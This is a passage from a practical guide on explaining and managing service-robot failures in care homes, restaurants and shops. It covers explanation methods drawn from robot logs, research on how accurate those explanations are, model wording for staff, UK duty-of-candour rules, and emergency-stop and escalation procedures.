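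People with little experience of robots asked for simple facts more often than more experienced people did. Details of what the robot did made up 23.3% of their questions, compared with 15.7% for the experienced group, and the surroundings made up 9.8%, compared with 3.1%. Most residents, customers and care workers are probably closer to the inexperienced group. The written reports prompted far more questions about details than the videos did (36% against 16%), because they left more out. A manager reading a patrol log is in a similar position, and may need more detail in the log rather than a more sophisticated explanation.

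The participants were 32 years old on average, watched clips that lasted about 35 seconds and never met the robots. One researcher devised the categories and sorted all the questions. A second person sorted a sample of 96 and agreed with the first on 79% of them. The shares are a good guide to the range of questions a robot may face, but they don't reliably predict how often residents will ask each kind.

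### How a robot can explain itself from its records

A robot can answer such questions truthfully only if its software has kept the relevant facts. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (Gebellí, Garrell and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for a robot that patrols a hospital rehabilitation unit. When the robot detects a hazard, such as a patient on the floor, or has a fault, it sends an alert to the phones of all nursing staff, who can then ask for an explanation. Sample questions include why the robot raised no alarm in a particular room and how to reset it.

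The version that worked best produces an explanation as follows:

1. The software takes the robot's recent log entries and keeps only the causes and circumstances needed for the answer.
2. A language model turns them into a full explanation.
3. The software searches a record of what this member of staff has learned from earlier explanations, looking for facts related to the new one.
4. It estimates how likely the person is to remember each of those facts.
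5. If it found any, a second request to the language model shortens the explanation. Otherwise the full version goes out.

After each explanation, another request to the language model picks out what the person has presumably learned and adds it to the record.

The fourth step uses a forgetting curve, P = e^(−λt), where P is the probability that the person still remembers the fact, t is the time since they last heard it and λ is the rate at which they forget. If λ were 0.05 per day, an invented value, the probability would be about 70% after a week and 22% after 30 days. The system would therefore shorten an explanation more for a nurse who heard a similar one last week than for a nurse who heard it last month.

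In simulated conversations, explanations of a familiar topic were 39% shorter after a week and 26% shorter after a month, while those of an unfamiliar topic were less than 5% shorter. Unshortened explanations averaged 509 characters, so shorter ones would be easier to read on a phone at night. But no nurses took part, and if the system's estimate of what a nurse remembers from earlier explanations is wrong, it may leave out a detail the nurse has forgotten. The system also gave the language model only the robot's last five minutes of activity, which is enough for a nurse answering an alert but not for a manager asking at 9 a.m. about something that happened at 2 a.m.

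A robot also runs several programs, for example to plan tasks, find its way and speak, and any of them may have caused the problem. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gives each program its own explainer and adds a selector to choose between them. The selector first checks whether the robot's plan was invalid or one of its skills failed, and if so, it chooses the explainer for that part. Otherwise, a language model picks the explainer that best fits the question.

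The speech explainer has a fixed sentence for the only kind of failure it covers, running out of time during a long utterance. The navigation explainer uses a language model to read the navigation program's logs. Having separate explainers works well when the robot's software has registered a failure. If the robot missed a fall, its software would have registered no failure, so the selector would have to rely on the wording of the question alone.

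### A counterfactual for the patrol robot

HEXAR's explainer for asking people for help uses counterfactuals, which say what would have had to be different for the robot to act otherwise. *Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* (Love, Andriella and Alenyà, 2025) presents a way to generate counterfactuals for robots that run on behaviour trees. A behaviour tree is a branching set of checks and actions that the software runs through repeatedly. A "sequence" in the tree carries out its steps in order and stops at the first one that fails, while a "fallback" tries its options in order until one succeeds.

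Suppose that the patrol robot's tree is a fallback with two options. The first is a sequence:

- check that the door is open
- check that the robot has sent no alert from this room in the past ten minutes
- check that the image software gives a score of at least 0.70 for a person on the floor
- send an alert

The second option is to move on to the next room.

At 2:10 am a resident is lying on the floor of room 12, half hidden by the bed, and the robot moves on without sending an alert. In the morning the manager asks why it did that instead of sending one. She has to state both what happened and what she expected, because the method works by finding the difference between the two.

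The software goes back to the values it saved at 2:10. It uses a causal model, a map of which facts and steps affect one another, to rule out everything that could not have affected the alert, such as the robot's speaker volume. It then changes one remaining fact at a time and works out what the tree would have done.

| Recorded at 2:10 am | Changed to | Would the robot have sent an alert? |
|---|---|---|
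| Door open | Door closed | No |
| No recent alert from the room | Alert five minutes earlier | No |
| Score of 0.55 | Score of 0.70 or more | Yes |

Only the last change produces an alert, so the explanation is: "The robot sent no alert because the score for a person on the floor was 0.55. If the score had been 0.70 or higher, the robot would have sent one." If no single change had worked, the software would have tried changing two facts together. It would also list the failed check as a reason, which is true but less informative for the manager.

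The manager now knows that the image software picked up something in room 12 but scored it too low. She could move the bed, or ask the provider about lowering the threshold, which would cause more false alarms. If the score had been 0.02, a slightly lower threshold would not have helped.

However, the score comes from image software outside the tree, so the method can't explain why it was 0.55 unless the developers have added the factors that affect it to the causal model. It also wouldn't suggest a lower threshold by itself, because the search changes only recorded facts and steps, and the threshold in this example is a fixed part of the rule.

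In an example from Love and colleagues, a robot ends a memory exercise early, and a caregiver asks why it did not repeat the sequence instead. The answer is that the user's frustration level was 0.8, and that the robot would have repeated the sequence at 0.7 or lower. In a real service, the 0.8 would be the software's estimate, even though it sounds like a fact about the user. A caregiver who was in the room may know that the user was merely tired.

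### Does the explanation give the real cause?

An explanation is faithful if it states what actually caused the robot's action. A language model can write a convincing explanation without access to that cause, so the fluency of an explanation is not evidence that it is faithful.

The best measurements come from Love and colleagues' test of HEXAR. They staged 20 situations with a real robot in a studio apartment, such as putting obstacles in its way or plugging it into its charger, so they knew the true cause each time. They varied the task and the question to get 180 explanations from each of three systems. Three of the researchers then judged the explanations without knowing which system had produced them.

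| | HEXAR | One language model reads all the logs | Every explainer answers and a language model combines the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the true cause | 97% | 73% | 92% |
| Contains a false statement | 7% | 28% | 32% |
| Gives the true cause and nothing false | 93% | 66% | 67% |
| Average time | 1.73 seconds | 7.86 seconds | 10.05 seconds |

Giving a language model more information did not make its answers more reliable. When the robot was on its charger, HEXAR correctly answered that charging disables navigation. The system that combined every explainer's answer gave the same cause but falsely added that the robot's plan had also been wrong, and a listener would have no way to tell which statement was true.

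HEXAR's figures may be optimistic, because the researchers built its explainers for the robot and the kinds of failure they then tested. They also used a fairly small language model that runs on a consumer graphics card, and a stronger one might narrow the gap. About one explanation in 14 (7%) contained a false statement, which is a lot if an explanation goes into a resident's record.

The counterfactual method did better on a narrower test. Love and colleagues changed one fact in a simulation and, whenever this changed the robot's behaviour, checked whether the method identified that fact. It did so in all 687 such cases with randomly generated behaviour trees and in all 196 in the simulated memory exercise. But the method passed if the right fact appeared anywhere in its list of reasons. In the memory exercise, the lists averaged about ten reasons and the longest had 37, so someone still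 has to choose which reason to pass on. The result also depends on the causal model being right, which was easy to ensure in a simulation the researchers had written themselves.

Gebellí and colleagues checked by hand a tenth of the explanations from their hospital and kitchen robots and found them truthful. They had expected this because they gave the language model a curated account of the causes. The check shows that the model could rephrase a correct cause, which is easier than finding one in a night's logs.

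A confident tone makes errors harder to catch. The two blind or visually impaired participants in Young and colleagues' guide-robot study both said that the robot's definite way of speaking made them trust it, and one said that it wasn't guessing. Yet the versions of the robot that described the route sometimes announced a turn that wasn't there. One sighted participant noticed that what the robot said didn't match where it went, and was less satisfied as a result.

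Fixed sentences with blanks for the recorded facts may be safer. Love and colleagues cite a user study of behaviour-tree explanations in which people found such templates more understandable and trustworthy than text from a language model. A template can't answer an unexpected question, but a patrol robot has only a few kinds of alert, so a provider could write a sentence for each.

An explanation can faithfully report what a robot's software concluded and still be false. The guide robot's software did not detect walls or support beams, and some participants bumped into them. "Clear path ahead" could have matched everything in the robot's records when this happened. Similarly, "no alert, because no person was on the floor" might faithfully report what the patrol robot's software concluded, even though a resident was lying behind the bed.

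A manager can run a small version of the HEXAR test before relying on a robot's explanations. She can close a door on its route, leave it on its charger or put a blanket on the floor of an empty room, then ask the robot why it acted as it did. Because she knows the true cause, she can tell whether the explanation is right. To test how it explains a missed fall, she can lay a dummy behind a bed and check whether the robot says it could not see the whole floor.

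## What should staff say to the resident or customer?

Staff should first deal with what the person needs, then briefly say what the robot did, what they know about why, and what they have checked themselves. A care worker at two in the morning can't read the robot's logs, and the resident may be frightened or half asleep. The care worker can still explain honestly, because most of the explanation concerns things she can see.

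### An order for the explanation

1. Acknowledge what happened and attend to the person. Ask whether they are hurt, or clear the way, before explaining anything.
2. Say what the robot did, in plain words.
3. Give the reason, or admit that nobody knows it yet.
4. Say what a member of staff has checked.
5. Offer a remedy, or another way of getting the service.
6. Say how the person can object, and to whom.

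This order is an untested proposal that draws on care guidance and research on service failures. The person's need comes first because someone with a sore hip or a blocked path has little patience for an explanation of the robot's sensors. The third and fourth steps are separate so that the person can tell what the robot reported from what a member of staff has seen, because the two deserve different amounts of trust. For example, staff might say, "The robot reported someone on the floor" and "I've looked, and the floor is clear."

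People have a legal right to an explanation or a human review of some decisions, but staff don't need to work out which ones before telling someone how to complain. Not every event needs all six steps. For example, staff don't need to say anything if the robot pauses in the aisle for three seconds and then drives on.

### What to leave out

When staff don't know why a robot made a decision, they can say "I don't know yet, but I'll ask the manager to find out", provided that somebody does find out and tells the resident. Staff may be tempted to invent a reason because "I don't know" feels unhelpful, but an invented reason can hide the real cause. Suppose a care worker tells a resident that her blanket set off an alert, when a reflection in the wardrobe mirror did. The resident puts the blanket away and the alerts continue, but the manager reads "blanket" in the record and never looks at the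 mirror.

Staff shouldn't blame the person either. Even if a customer stood in the robot's path, the restaurant chose to send the robot down an aisle where customers stand. Blaming the robot won't help the restaurant much. *Service robot failure* (Bruder and Paul, 2026) describes an experiment by Ryoo and colleagues (2024) in which customers blamed the employee for a human mistake but the firm when a robot made the same mistake. A waiter can say what the robot did, as long as he also takes charge of fixing the problem.

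Third, staff should avoid presenting the robot's output as fact. The CQC warns that AI can make up information and present it with authority. Staff who repeat an output without qualification add their own authority to it. Before anyone has checked, staff can accurately say "The robot reported a possible fall", but "You've had a fall" may be wrong.

### Wording for the three robots

In the first example, the patrol robot reports a possible fall. The care worker finds the resident awake in bed, with a blanket on the floor, and says:

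> "I'm sorry I woke you. Are you all right? Does anything hurt? The robot sent an alert that someone might be on the floor. I've looked round the bed and can't see anything wrong. This blanket may have set it off, but I'm not sure. Shall I stay a minute, or let you sleep? If you don't want the robot checking your room, you can tell me or the manager."

A poor version would be: "Your blanket set the robot off. You're fine, go back to sleep." This states a guess as fact and blames the resident for the false alarm. Worse, the staff member tells her she is fine without asking her. She may have fallen and climbed back into bed, in which case the alert was correct.

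In the restaurant, the waiter should start moving the delivery robot before he has finished his first sentence:

> "I'm sorry the robot is in your way. I'm moving it now. It stopped because there was a bag in the aisle, and I've put that under the table. I'll keep the robot on the other side of the room while you're here. If you'd like to talk to the manager, I'll bring her over."

If the waiter didn't see what stopped the robot, he should say so. He should also offer to bring the manager over, because a customer who has just been stuck in an aisle shouldn't have to cross the room to complain.

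Suppose a robot stops near a customer in a wheelchair and a staff member says, "It's stopped for safety reasons. Could you back up a bit so it can get past?" "Safety reasons" doesn't explain what stopped the robot. Asking the customer to make room for the machine also treats the wheelchair as the obstacle.

### A match at the shop entrance

With the entrance robot, the assistant needs to say nothing about a match that the check doesn't support, and can simply serve the customer. The assistant needs an explanation if they have already stopped someone and then realise that the match was wrong:

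> "I'm sorry I stopped you by mistake. Our camera software flagged you as a possible match for someone else. I've compared the pictures and I can see it isn't you. You're welcome to carry on, and I can help you find what you came in for. If you'd like to complain, or ask what we've recorded about you, the manager can help now."

The poor version is: "The system says you're banned for shoplifting. You'll have to leave." This presents the system's match as fact, accuses the customer of a crime where other people can hear and offers no way to object.

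Talking to the customer a few steps away from the queue usually gives enough privacy. A back office would be more private, but taking the customer there could feel like detention, so the assistant should stay within sight of the exit and not stand in front of it. The assistant also shouldn't read out the name or reason attached to the stored picture, or show the customer the picture, because if the match is wrong, that information is about somebody else. The manager can deal with a request to see it.

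When a robot stops a customer at the door, staff are better placed to deliver the message, because they can weigh her answer and decide to let her in, and the robot can't. SERVSIG's *When robots feel less judging than humans* (2026), an article from a network of service researchers, reports that consumers feel less judged by a robot than by a person, which makes them more willing to use services they might otherwise avoid. But this benefit applies to people who want a service and find it embarrassing, whereas a customer stopped at the door by a talking robot is stopped in front of other people.

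If the check supports the match, the assistant can ask for a quiet word and say, "I think the shop has asked you not to come in, and I want to make sure I've got the right person." This wording doesn't mention an offence and allows that the assistant may be wrong. If the customer disputes it and the assistant can't confirm who she is, the assistant should apologise and serve her.

### Is an apology enough?

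Bruder and Paul ran five online experiments in which people in the United States imagined that a restaurant robot had brought them the wrong dish. The robot always apologised, explained that its voice recognition did not always work perfectly, and brought the right dish. In four of the experiments, some participants also got a discount on the bill. Participants gave ratings from 1 to 7.

| Discount | Participants | What they rated | Mean without discount | Mean with discount | Partial eta squared |
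|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 201 | The restaurant's brand | 4.43 | 4.91 | 0.03 |
| 35% | 189 | The restaurant's brand | 4.03 | 4.68 | 0.05 |
| 25% | 139 | The restaurant's brand | 4.84 | 5.54 | 0.06 |
| 35% | 158 | Satisfaction with the robot | 3.59 | 4.46 | 0.07 |

Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in ratings that the discount accounts for, after excluding what the experiment's other factors explain. Values of 0.03 to 0.07 are small to medium by the usual convention. The discount helped, but most of the variation in customers' ratings came from something else.

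The 25% discount raised the brand's rating by 0.70 points and the 40% discount by only 0.48. The experiments differed in other ways, such as whether participants heard the robot or read its words, so this doesn't prove that smaller discounts work better, but it does suggest that a restaurant needn't start with a large one.

The robot's voice mattered when there was no discount. Bruder and Paul had a voice actor record the robot's lines twice, once naturally and once imitating a synthetic voice. Without a discount, the natural voice raised the brand's rating from 4.10 to 4.73 in the first experiment and from 3.53 to 4.53 in the second (partial eta squared 0.03 and 0.06). With a discount, the voice made no significant difference. Giving the robot a head, arms and legs made no significant difference either. *The influence of an additional robot apology and robot gender* (2025) similarly found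 that a robot stepping in after a human employee's mistake had more effect if customers got no compensation.

A waiter who can't offer money should probably apologise especially carefully, although the speakers in these experiments were robots. Every participant got both an apology and an explanation, so the experiments can't show how much either one helped.

### Should a robot or a person put things right?

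What staff should say seems to depend on what the customer needs. *When Robots Say Sorry* (Nguyen, Tran Nguyen and Hancer, 2026) describes an experiment in which 311 people imagined that a robot had delivered the wrong meal. The researchers varied how far a robot or an employee led the response, and whether the apology offered either compensation or empathy and an explanation. Participants were most inclined to stay loyal when the robot led and offered compensation. When an employee was involved, empathy and an explanation worked better. The article, a summary in the researchers' university magazine, gives no effect sizes, and 74% of the participants were men.

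Two studies of AI without a robot body support a similar division of work. *The Feeling Skills Gap* reports three experiments in which customers thought a company cared less about their needs when a voice AI agent, rather than a person, handled a problem that called for empathy. There was no such gap for problems that called for analysis. *When customers know it's AI* gave participants identical messages about problems with online food deliveries. In emotionally charged cases, participants reacted negatively to the messages' human-like language, especially once they learned that AI had written the messages.

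A robot could therefore reasonably offer a refund to a customer who got the wrong soup, but a care home shouldn't ask its patrol robot or a chatbot to apologise to a family.

Customers' reactions also depend on who made the mistake. *Human vs. robot service provider agents in service failures* (Huang and Lo, 2025) compared hotel failures by people, human-like robots and machine-like robots. The more human the provider, the less customers forgave the failure and the more they expected the hotel to do about it. This held only when customers got what they came for but were unhappy with how it was provided, not when they didn't get it at all. Restaurant customers may therefore be more patient with slow service from a machine-like robot than from a waiter, but the restaurant shouldn't count on extra patience if the meal never comes.

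After a robot fails, staff shouldn't assume that the customer wants a person instead. *Robot or human?* found that a robot's failure had no significant effect on customers' intention to switch to human service. Asking is easy and leaves the choice to the customer.

Restaurant results may not carry over to care. In *From cafés to clinics*, Merdin-Uygur and Ozturkcan (2025) had 402 people interact with a healthcare or food-service bot that failed when someone's speech interfered with it. Participants' attitudes were significantly more negative when the healthcare bot failed. Staff can reasonably offer a discount for a wrong dish, but a resident who had spent two hours on the floor would find that offer insulting.

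### What older adults wanted to hear

Participants in Bruder and Paul's experiments were 34 to 45 years old on average. In *When to Explain*, a short report at a human-robot interaction conference in March 2026, Love, Bermejo and colleagues studied eight people who lived independently in sheltered housing and had an average age of 82. After workshops and interviews with caregivers, the researchers programmed a wheeled robot to fetch household objects, and each participant asked it for five objects at home.

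The researchers made the robot fail twice, once at grasping the object and once at reaching its destination. Across the five attempts, it described its plan, warned that it might fail, gave updates on the way or said afterwards what had happened. Six of the participants later discussed the robot in two focus groups of three.

At home, participants mostly wanted short, direct explanations and cared more about whether the robot did its job. When it failed, they wanted to know the cause so they could act on it. One participant wanted the robot to say that an obstacle had kept it from picking up an orange, because then a person could check. Participants showed little interest in how the robot reached its decisions and would rather have told it where to search.

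The two focus groups then disagreed about how much the robot should explain. One liked longer explanations because the robot's talk felt like company. The other wanted as little explanation as possible, even after a failure. The participant who had wanted to hear about the obstacle was in this second group, and now complained about having to wait five minutes for a robot to explain something.

A study of eight people is too small to show what most older adults prefer. The robot was also slow, which probably made its explanations more annoying, and some participants thought it was meant for people less mobile than themselves. But when the same person gives different answers on different days, a preference written in a care plan is only a starting point. Staff can explain what happened in one or two sentences, including anything the resident can do about the problem, and then ask whether she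 wants to hear more. The model wording above is too long for some residents, who may want only the apology, the question about pain and a quiet room.

### Adapting the explanation to the person

In *A field study to explore user experiences with socially assistive robots*, Hofstede, Askari and colleagues (2025) put talking robots in the homes of older people in Italy, Switzerland and the Netherlands for two to six weeks. They interviewed 90 people, including family and professional caregivers. They found that personalisation and interactivity mattered most to users' experience, and that dignity also mattered. The robots spoke reminders but couldn't respond to speech, so a user with a question had to ask a person.

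In England, the NHS's Accessible Information Standard requires publicly funded adult social care services to find out what communication support people with a disability or sensory loss need, record it and provide it. A night worker can check this record before she has to explain a robot to a resident. CQC's *Regulation 20* (2022), the regulator's guidance on being open after something goes wrong, gives examples of support, including interpreters, information in accessible formats, and advocates, who help people understand and speak up.

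A resident with dementia may need one idea at a time, with a pause after each. "You're safe. I came to check on you" addresses the worry she probably has. If she doesn't remember that the home has a robot, the care worker can call it "the machine in the corridor" and point to it. Testing her memory with "Don't you remember? We told you about it" only embarrasses her. The worker may have to repeat the explanation an hour later, and it should still be true then.

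Many residents take out their hearing aids at night, so the care worker can put on a light, face the resident and offer the hearing aids before explaining anything. A card reading "The robot reported a possible fall. Are you hurt?" works better than shouting, which distorts speech and may wake the resident next door. The card should be in large print if the resident also has poor sight.

A translated card or a phone app may be enough to tell someone with limited English that the way is clear, but an injury, a ban from a shop or a question of consent needs an interpreter. Relatives may soften bad news or leave out a question, and a child shouldn't have to interpret an accusation against a parent. The Accessible Information Standard doesn't cover people whose only difficulty is with English, so the manager has to arrange translation and interpreting separately.

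Children need to hear first that they are not in trouble. A waiter can crouch down and say, "The robot stopped because you were close. That's what it's meant to do." The waiter can then explain the rest to the adult with the child. If the entrance robot flags a child who is alone, the shop assistant shouldn't question the child about theft or search their bag. Rite Aid's search of an 11-year-old girl would have been unacceptable whatever staff had said to her.

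### Consent, capacity and relatives

If a resident can understand what happened, staff should tell her first and let her decide whether they also tell her family. Staff can ask her in advance which events she wants relatives to know about and at what hours to call them. For example, her daughter may want a call at any hour about a fall, but not a night call about something minor, such as a blanket.

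Mental capacity is the ability to make a particular decision when it arises, so a person may have capacity for one decision but not another. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which covers England and Wales, staff must presume that an adult has capacity, and must give them practical help with the decision before concluding that they lack it. A resident with dementia may not understand how software classifies shapes, but may still understand if staff say, "A machine looks into your room at night. Do you mind?"

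If she lacks capacity for that decision, someone with legal authority may be able to make it for her. Otherwise staff have to decide in her best interests and, where practicable, consult those close to her. Being next of kin doesn't by itself give a relative the power to consent. Whoever decides, staff should explain the decision to the resident as far as she can follow it, because it is her room.

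A resident can listen to an explanation without consenting to the robot. After a false alarm, for example, she may say that she no longer wants it to check on her. The CQC recognises that people may refuse care because nobody has explained the AI clearly, so the care worker should find out whether she has misunderstood something or understands the robot and simply dislikes it. The CQC also expects services to offer non-digital routes to care where people need them, which here could mean visits from a care worker. Without such an alternative, she has little real choice, even if staff tell her that she can refuse.

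### When a resident has come to harm

In England, the statutory duty of candour can require a care home to explain a serious injury. The formal procedure for care homes applies when something unintended or unexpected happens during care and, in a healthcare professional's reasonable opinion, the harm is serious enough. Such harm includes death, a shorter life expectancy, a change to the structure of the body, and an impairment, pain or psychological harm lasting at least 28 days. It also includes injuries that would lead to one of these without treatment.

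The CQC says that a fall nobody witnessed can qualify, and gives the example of a resident who broke his arm getting out of the bath. The duty applies even if nobody was at fault, so a home can't avoid it by showing that its robot worked as designed.

Suppose a care worker finds a resident behind her bed at four in the morning with a broken hip, and the patrol robot has sent no alert. The care worker can say sorry at once. An apology doesn't admit liability, and the CQC wants simple expressions of regret from the start, even while an investigation is under way. The registered manager or the care company is responsible for the formal steps but can delegate them. As soon as reasonably practicable, the home must:

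- tell the resident face to face, or the person lawfully acting for her if she lacks capacity
- apologise
- give a true account of all the facts it knows so far
- say what further enquiries it thinks appropriate
- follow up in writing with the account, another apology and the results of its enquiries
- keep a secure record

If the resident lacks capacity and her daughter is lawfully acting for her, the manager might say:

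> "I'm so sorry. Your mother fell in her room last night and broke her hip. A care worker found her at four o'clock. The patrol robot sent no alert, and we don't yet know why, or when she fell. We used to look in on her at two, but we stopped when we got the robot. We'll check its records, and I'll write to you with what we find."

The sentence about the two o'clock check is the hardest to say, but it belongs in the explanation because the home knows it and it is part of what happened. Saying "I'm afraid the robot malfunctioned" would be easier but might be false, because the robot may have worked exactly as designed, with the bed in the way.

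A bruise that heals in a week wouldn't normally trigger the formal procedure, but the home still has a general duty to be open about it. If the resident or her representative declines to talk, the home must record its attempts to reach them. The government's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* lists inconsistent application and a lack of training among its themes, so it would help for a manager to practise this conversation with staff. If the robot's records later show that the bed hid the resident from its camera, the manager has to include that in the letter too.

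## How should staff stop a robot and report that it seems wrong?

Staff need to learn how to stop a robot before they work beside it, because they won't have time to look it up when something goes wrong. In early 2026, for example, a humanoid robot hit a table while dancing for customers at a branch of Haidilao, a Chinese hot pot chain, in Cupertino, California.

KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* describes a two-minute video in which a robot waves its arms and kicks its legs while customers laugh and film it. It gets too close to a table and its hands hit the surface, sending chopsticks and sauce flying. One employee tries to pull it away and two more join her, but it keeps marching on the spot while they hold it, until it freezes mid-dance. *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the three had to duck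 repeatedly to avoid its arms, and that an employee said the only consequence was a few spilled sauces.

The video doesn't show why this happened. eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* quotes Haidilao's statement to NBC News that the robot "was not malfunctioning or out of control". The company said the movements were preprogrammed, a guest had asked for the robot to come closer, and the limited space had affected its performance. An employee told The Mercury News, as Ngo relays, that someone had accidentally started a more vigorous dance. Both accounts may be true, since the robot could have been in the wrong place because of the guest's request and also performing the wrong dance. Neither account involves a technical fault, but staff still had to stop the robot.

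Less is known about the stop controls and the training. Jacobs writes in *Watch this restaurant robot malfunction and scatter tableware during live performance* that the employee with the phone was "apparently" looking for controls in the robot's app. The American Bazaar relays TechCrunch's view that the robot looked like an X2, made by the Chinese company AgiBot, and adds that the robot may have had a kill switch that staff didn't know how to use. These are inferences, and the video would look the same if the restaurant had trained its staff well but left the controller in the office.

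If the robot was an X2, its manual covers much of what went wrong. AgiBot tells users to avoid cramped or crowded places, keep people at least a metre away, train every operator, and not intervene by hand while the robot is moving. The emergency stop is a combination of three buttons on a handheld controller. It makes every joint go limp, so the robot, which weighs about 35 kilograms, collapses. If staff had pressed it while three of them were holding the robot beside a hot pot table, they might have stopped its movements but created a new danger when it fell.

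### What the staff needed in writing

Whichever account is right, a few lines of instructions would have helped. An invented version for a dancing robot might read:

- The robot dances only on the marked square by the entrance, with at least a metre clear all round.
- Only the duty manager may move it. If a guest asks, say "It has to stay there, but do come and watch."
- Only the two slow dances may run while customers are in the room.
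- Whoever starts a dance holds the controller until it ends, and knows which buttons stop the robot and that it will fall.

The second line gives waiters a rule to point to when they refuse a guest's request to bring the robot closer. The request sounds harmless, and without a rule a waiter will probably agree. The third line is safer if the provider can lock the other dances, because staff can still select one by accident despite the instruction.

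The provider should supply the facts behind the first line. Under the EU's Machinery Regulation, the instructions for autonomous mobile machinery must specify its intended travel, working areas and danger zones. A manager in the EU can ask for these details before deciding where a robot may go. The rule may not cover a remote-controlled dancing robot, but it is still worth asking the provider for the same information.

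A good stop control needs little explanation. Guidance from the European Commission describes a red button on a yellow background that is easy to see, quick to reach and stops the hazard without creating further risks. According to *Explosion-proof emergency stop device* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Controls, Drives & Automation, one person must be able to trigger the stop with a single action, without having to think about the consequences. A stop command that uses three buttons on a game controller is hard to guess, and a stop control in an app on a locked phone is worse.

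Staff should also press the stop control at least once before they need it. In *E‑Stop Basics*, the robot maker Rainbow Robotics advises users to keep the emergency stop within reach during first tests and check that it halts the robot. A manager can let everyone on the rota try it on a quiet morning, following the provider's instructions if the robot falls when stopped.

*Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a more careful arrangement, used in workshops where dancers, some of them disabled, worked with robot arms. In a February 2024 session, a dancer was leaning back on cushions while the team tested a robot's movements nearby. One person's only task was to watch the robot with her hand over a red button. The dancer drew in both arms and glanced at her, and the man running the software made a worried noise and stood up. When the robot changed direction and moved quickly towards the dancer's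 legs, the power went off and it froze. People in the room had become uneasy several seconds before the robot came near anyone.

A restaurant could have someone watch its robot during a three-minute dance, but a care home can't have someone follow a patrol robot all night. The home has to rely more on limiting where the robot may go and on staff recognising when something is wrong.

### When to stop the robot or call someone

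Any one of six triggers is enough for staff to act. The list is a proposal, with examples from the three constructed cases.

| Trigger | Example | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Danger | The delivery robot pushes against a customer's chair | Stop the robot |
| Conflict with what staff see | The handset reports a match, but the pictures show two different people | Set the match aside and serve the customer |
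| Objection from the affected person | A resident says the robot at her door frightens her | Keep it away from her door and look in on her instead |
| Repeated errors | Room 12 sets off a third false alarm in a week | Keep answering the alerts, and report the room |
| Operation outside permitted conditions | Someone has sent the delivery robot onto the terrace | Stop it and bring it back |
| Missed event | A care worker finds a resident on the floor, and no alert came | Help the resident, then stop relying on the robot |

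Staff don't need to know what caused a problem before they stop the robot and report it. A waiter who sees a robot pushing a chair can let the provider find out whether a sensor failed or someone loaded the wrong map.

An objection matters even when the robot is working as designed. A customer who disputes a face match may be lying, but she may also be the only person in the shop who knows the match is wrong.

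Repeated errors are easy to overlook because different people see them. If three care workers each get one false alarm from room 12 on different nights, none of them sees the error repeat. The home needs a shared tally, which can be a sheet of paper by the office phone, and a threshold at which somebody must act. A threshold of three errors in a week is arbitrary, but a rule about "frequent errors" would leave each worker to decide alone what counts as frequent. Without a threshold, errors can continue as they did at Rite Aid, where a picture stayed in the database despite repeated bad matches.

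### People's reactions are a warning

Customers and residents often notice an error before staff do, and they usually show it. Stiber, Khan and colleagues (2026, *Signal or 'Noise'*) put a coffee-making robot arm in a university hallway for about three weeks, six hours a day, with no researcher present. They recorded 39 orders by 49 people. They had programmed the robot to make occasional mistakes, such as forgetting the cup, and it also made unplanned ones.

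People reacted to 42 of the 43 errors. They took 18.81 seconds on average, counted from when the error was first recognisable on the video. The standard deviation was 36.56 seconds, almost twice the average, so a few very slow reactions probably raised the average and most people reacted sooner. For 25 of the errors (58.14%), someone also volunteered information about what had gone wrong. One participant said that the robot had dropped the capsule and wouldn't be able to brew without it.

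A waiter who hears something like that learns what is wrong without having to ask. But while groups volunteered information for 95.65% of the errors they saw, people on their own did so for only 15.00%. A resident alone in her room at night may therefore say nothing about a robot that behaves oddly, and a care worker who wants to know has to ask her.

Some reactions are also better warnings than others:

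| Reaction | Share of the 43 errors | Share of the 39 orders, outside errors |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 60% | 62% |
| Leaning in | 47% | 41% |
| Helping the robot by hand | 44% | 0% |
| Shocked expression | 23% | 3% |
| Grimacing | 21% | 0% |

The comparison is rough because the columns count different things, but smiles were about as common when the robot worked as when it failed. This is consistent with what happened in Cupertino, where customers laughed and filmed while sauce flew off the table. Staff should pay more attention to a grimace, or to someone reaching in to help, than to a smile.

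Reaching into a robot's working space can be dangerous. The coffee robot paused whenever its camera detected a hand there, but another robot may not. Some participants also caused new errors by helping, because the robot couldn't recognise that they had helped. Staff should ask customers to stand back and then deal with the robot themselves.

People may react less to a robot as they get used to it. Three of the seven people who came back to the coffee robot began to walk away or look at their phones while it worked. Employees who see a robot every day may do the same, so when a robot surprises a new colleague or a visitor, it is worth checking why.

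Stiber and colleagues studied people who were awake, had chosen to order a drink and could see the robot fail. When a robot doesn't detect a resident's fall, only the resident has anything to react to, and she may be unable to call out.

### Who does what, and how quickly

The general structure of the following table is based on safety law, robot manuals and research on speaking up, but nobody has tested the table in a care home, restaurant or shop. The times are proposals for each manager to adjust.

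| Who | May do without asking | How soon | At night or when working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone on duty, including agency staff | Stop the robot or set its output aside | At once | The same |
| Shift lead | Make the person safe, keep the robot stopped and choose a substitute service | At once if someone is hurt, otherwise within 5 minutes | A lone worker has the shift lead's authority and phones the on-call manager |
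| Service manager | Withdraw the robot and decide when it returns | Within 15 minutes, by phone, after danger or a missed event; otherwise by the end of the shift | An on-call deputy has the same authority; if neither answers, the robot stays out of use |
| Provider | Investigate the cause and check whether other robots have the same fault | First reply the same day after danger or a missed event, otherwise within three working days | If the provider has no night line, the robot stays out of use until it replies |

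The provider will keep to these times only if they are in the contract, so the manager has to negotiate them before the robot arrives.

Anyone may stop the robot, but fewer people may restart it, because a mistaken restart can do more harm than an unnecessary stop. If a waiter stops the delivery robot for no good reason, his colleagues carry plates for an hour, but if he restarts one that has just driven into a customer, it may do so again. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026), a feasibility study for factories, describes a design in which the robot can't move after any stop until an operator has cleared the cause and confirmed this on a control panel. The study cites European standards for the principle that a machine must not restart by itself.

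A restaurant shouldn't apply the rule to every pause, or a waiter would have to phone the manager each time a handbag blocked the robot's path. If the waiter has found and removed what stopped the robot, he can let it continue. If the robot touched someone, or nobody knows why it stopped, the manager decides whether it continues.

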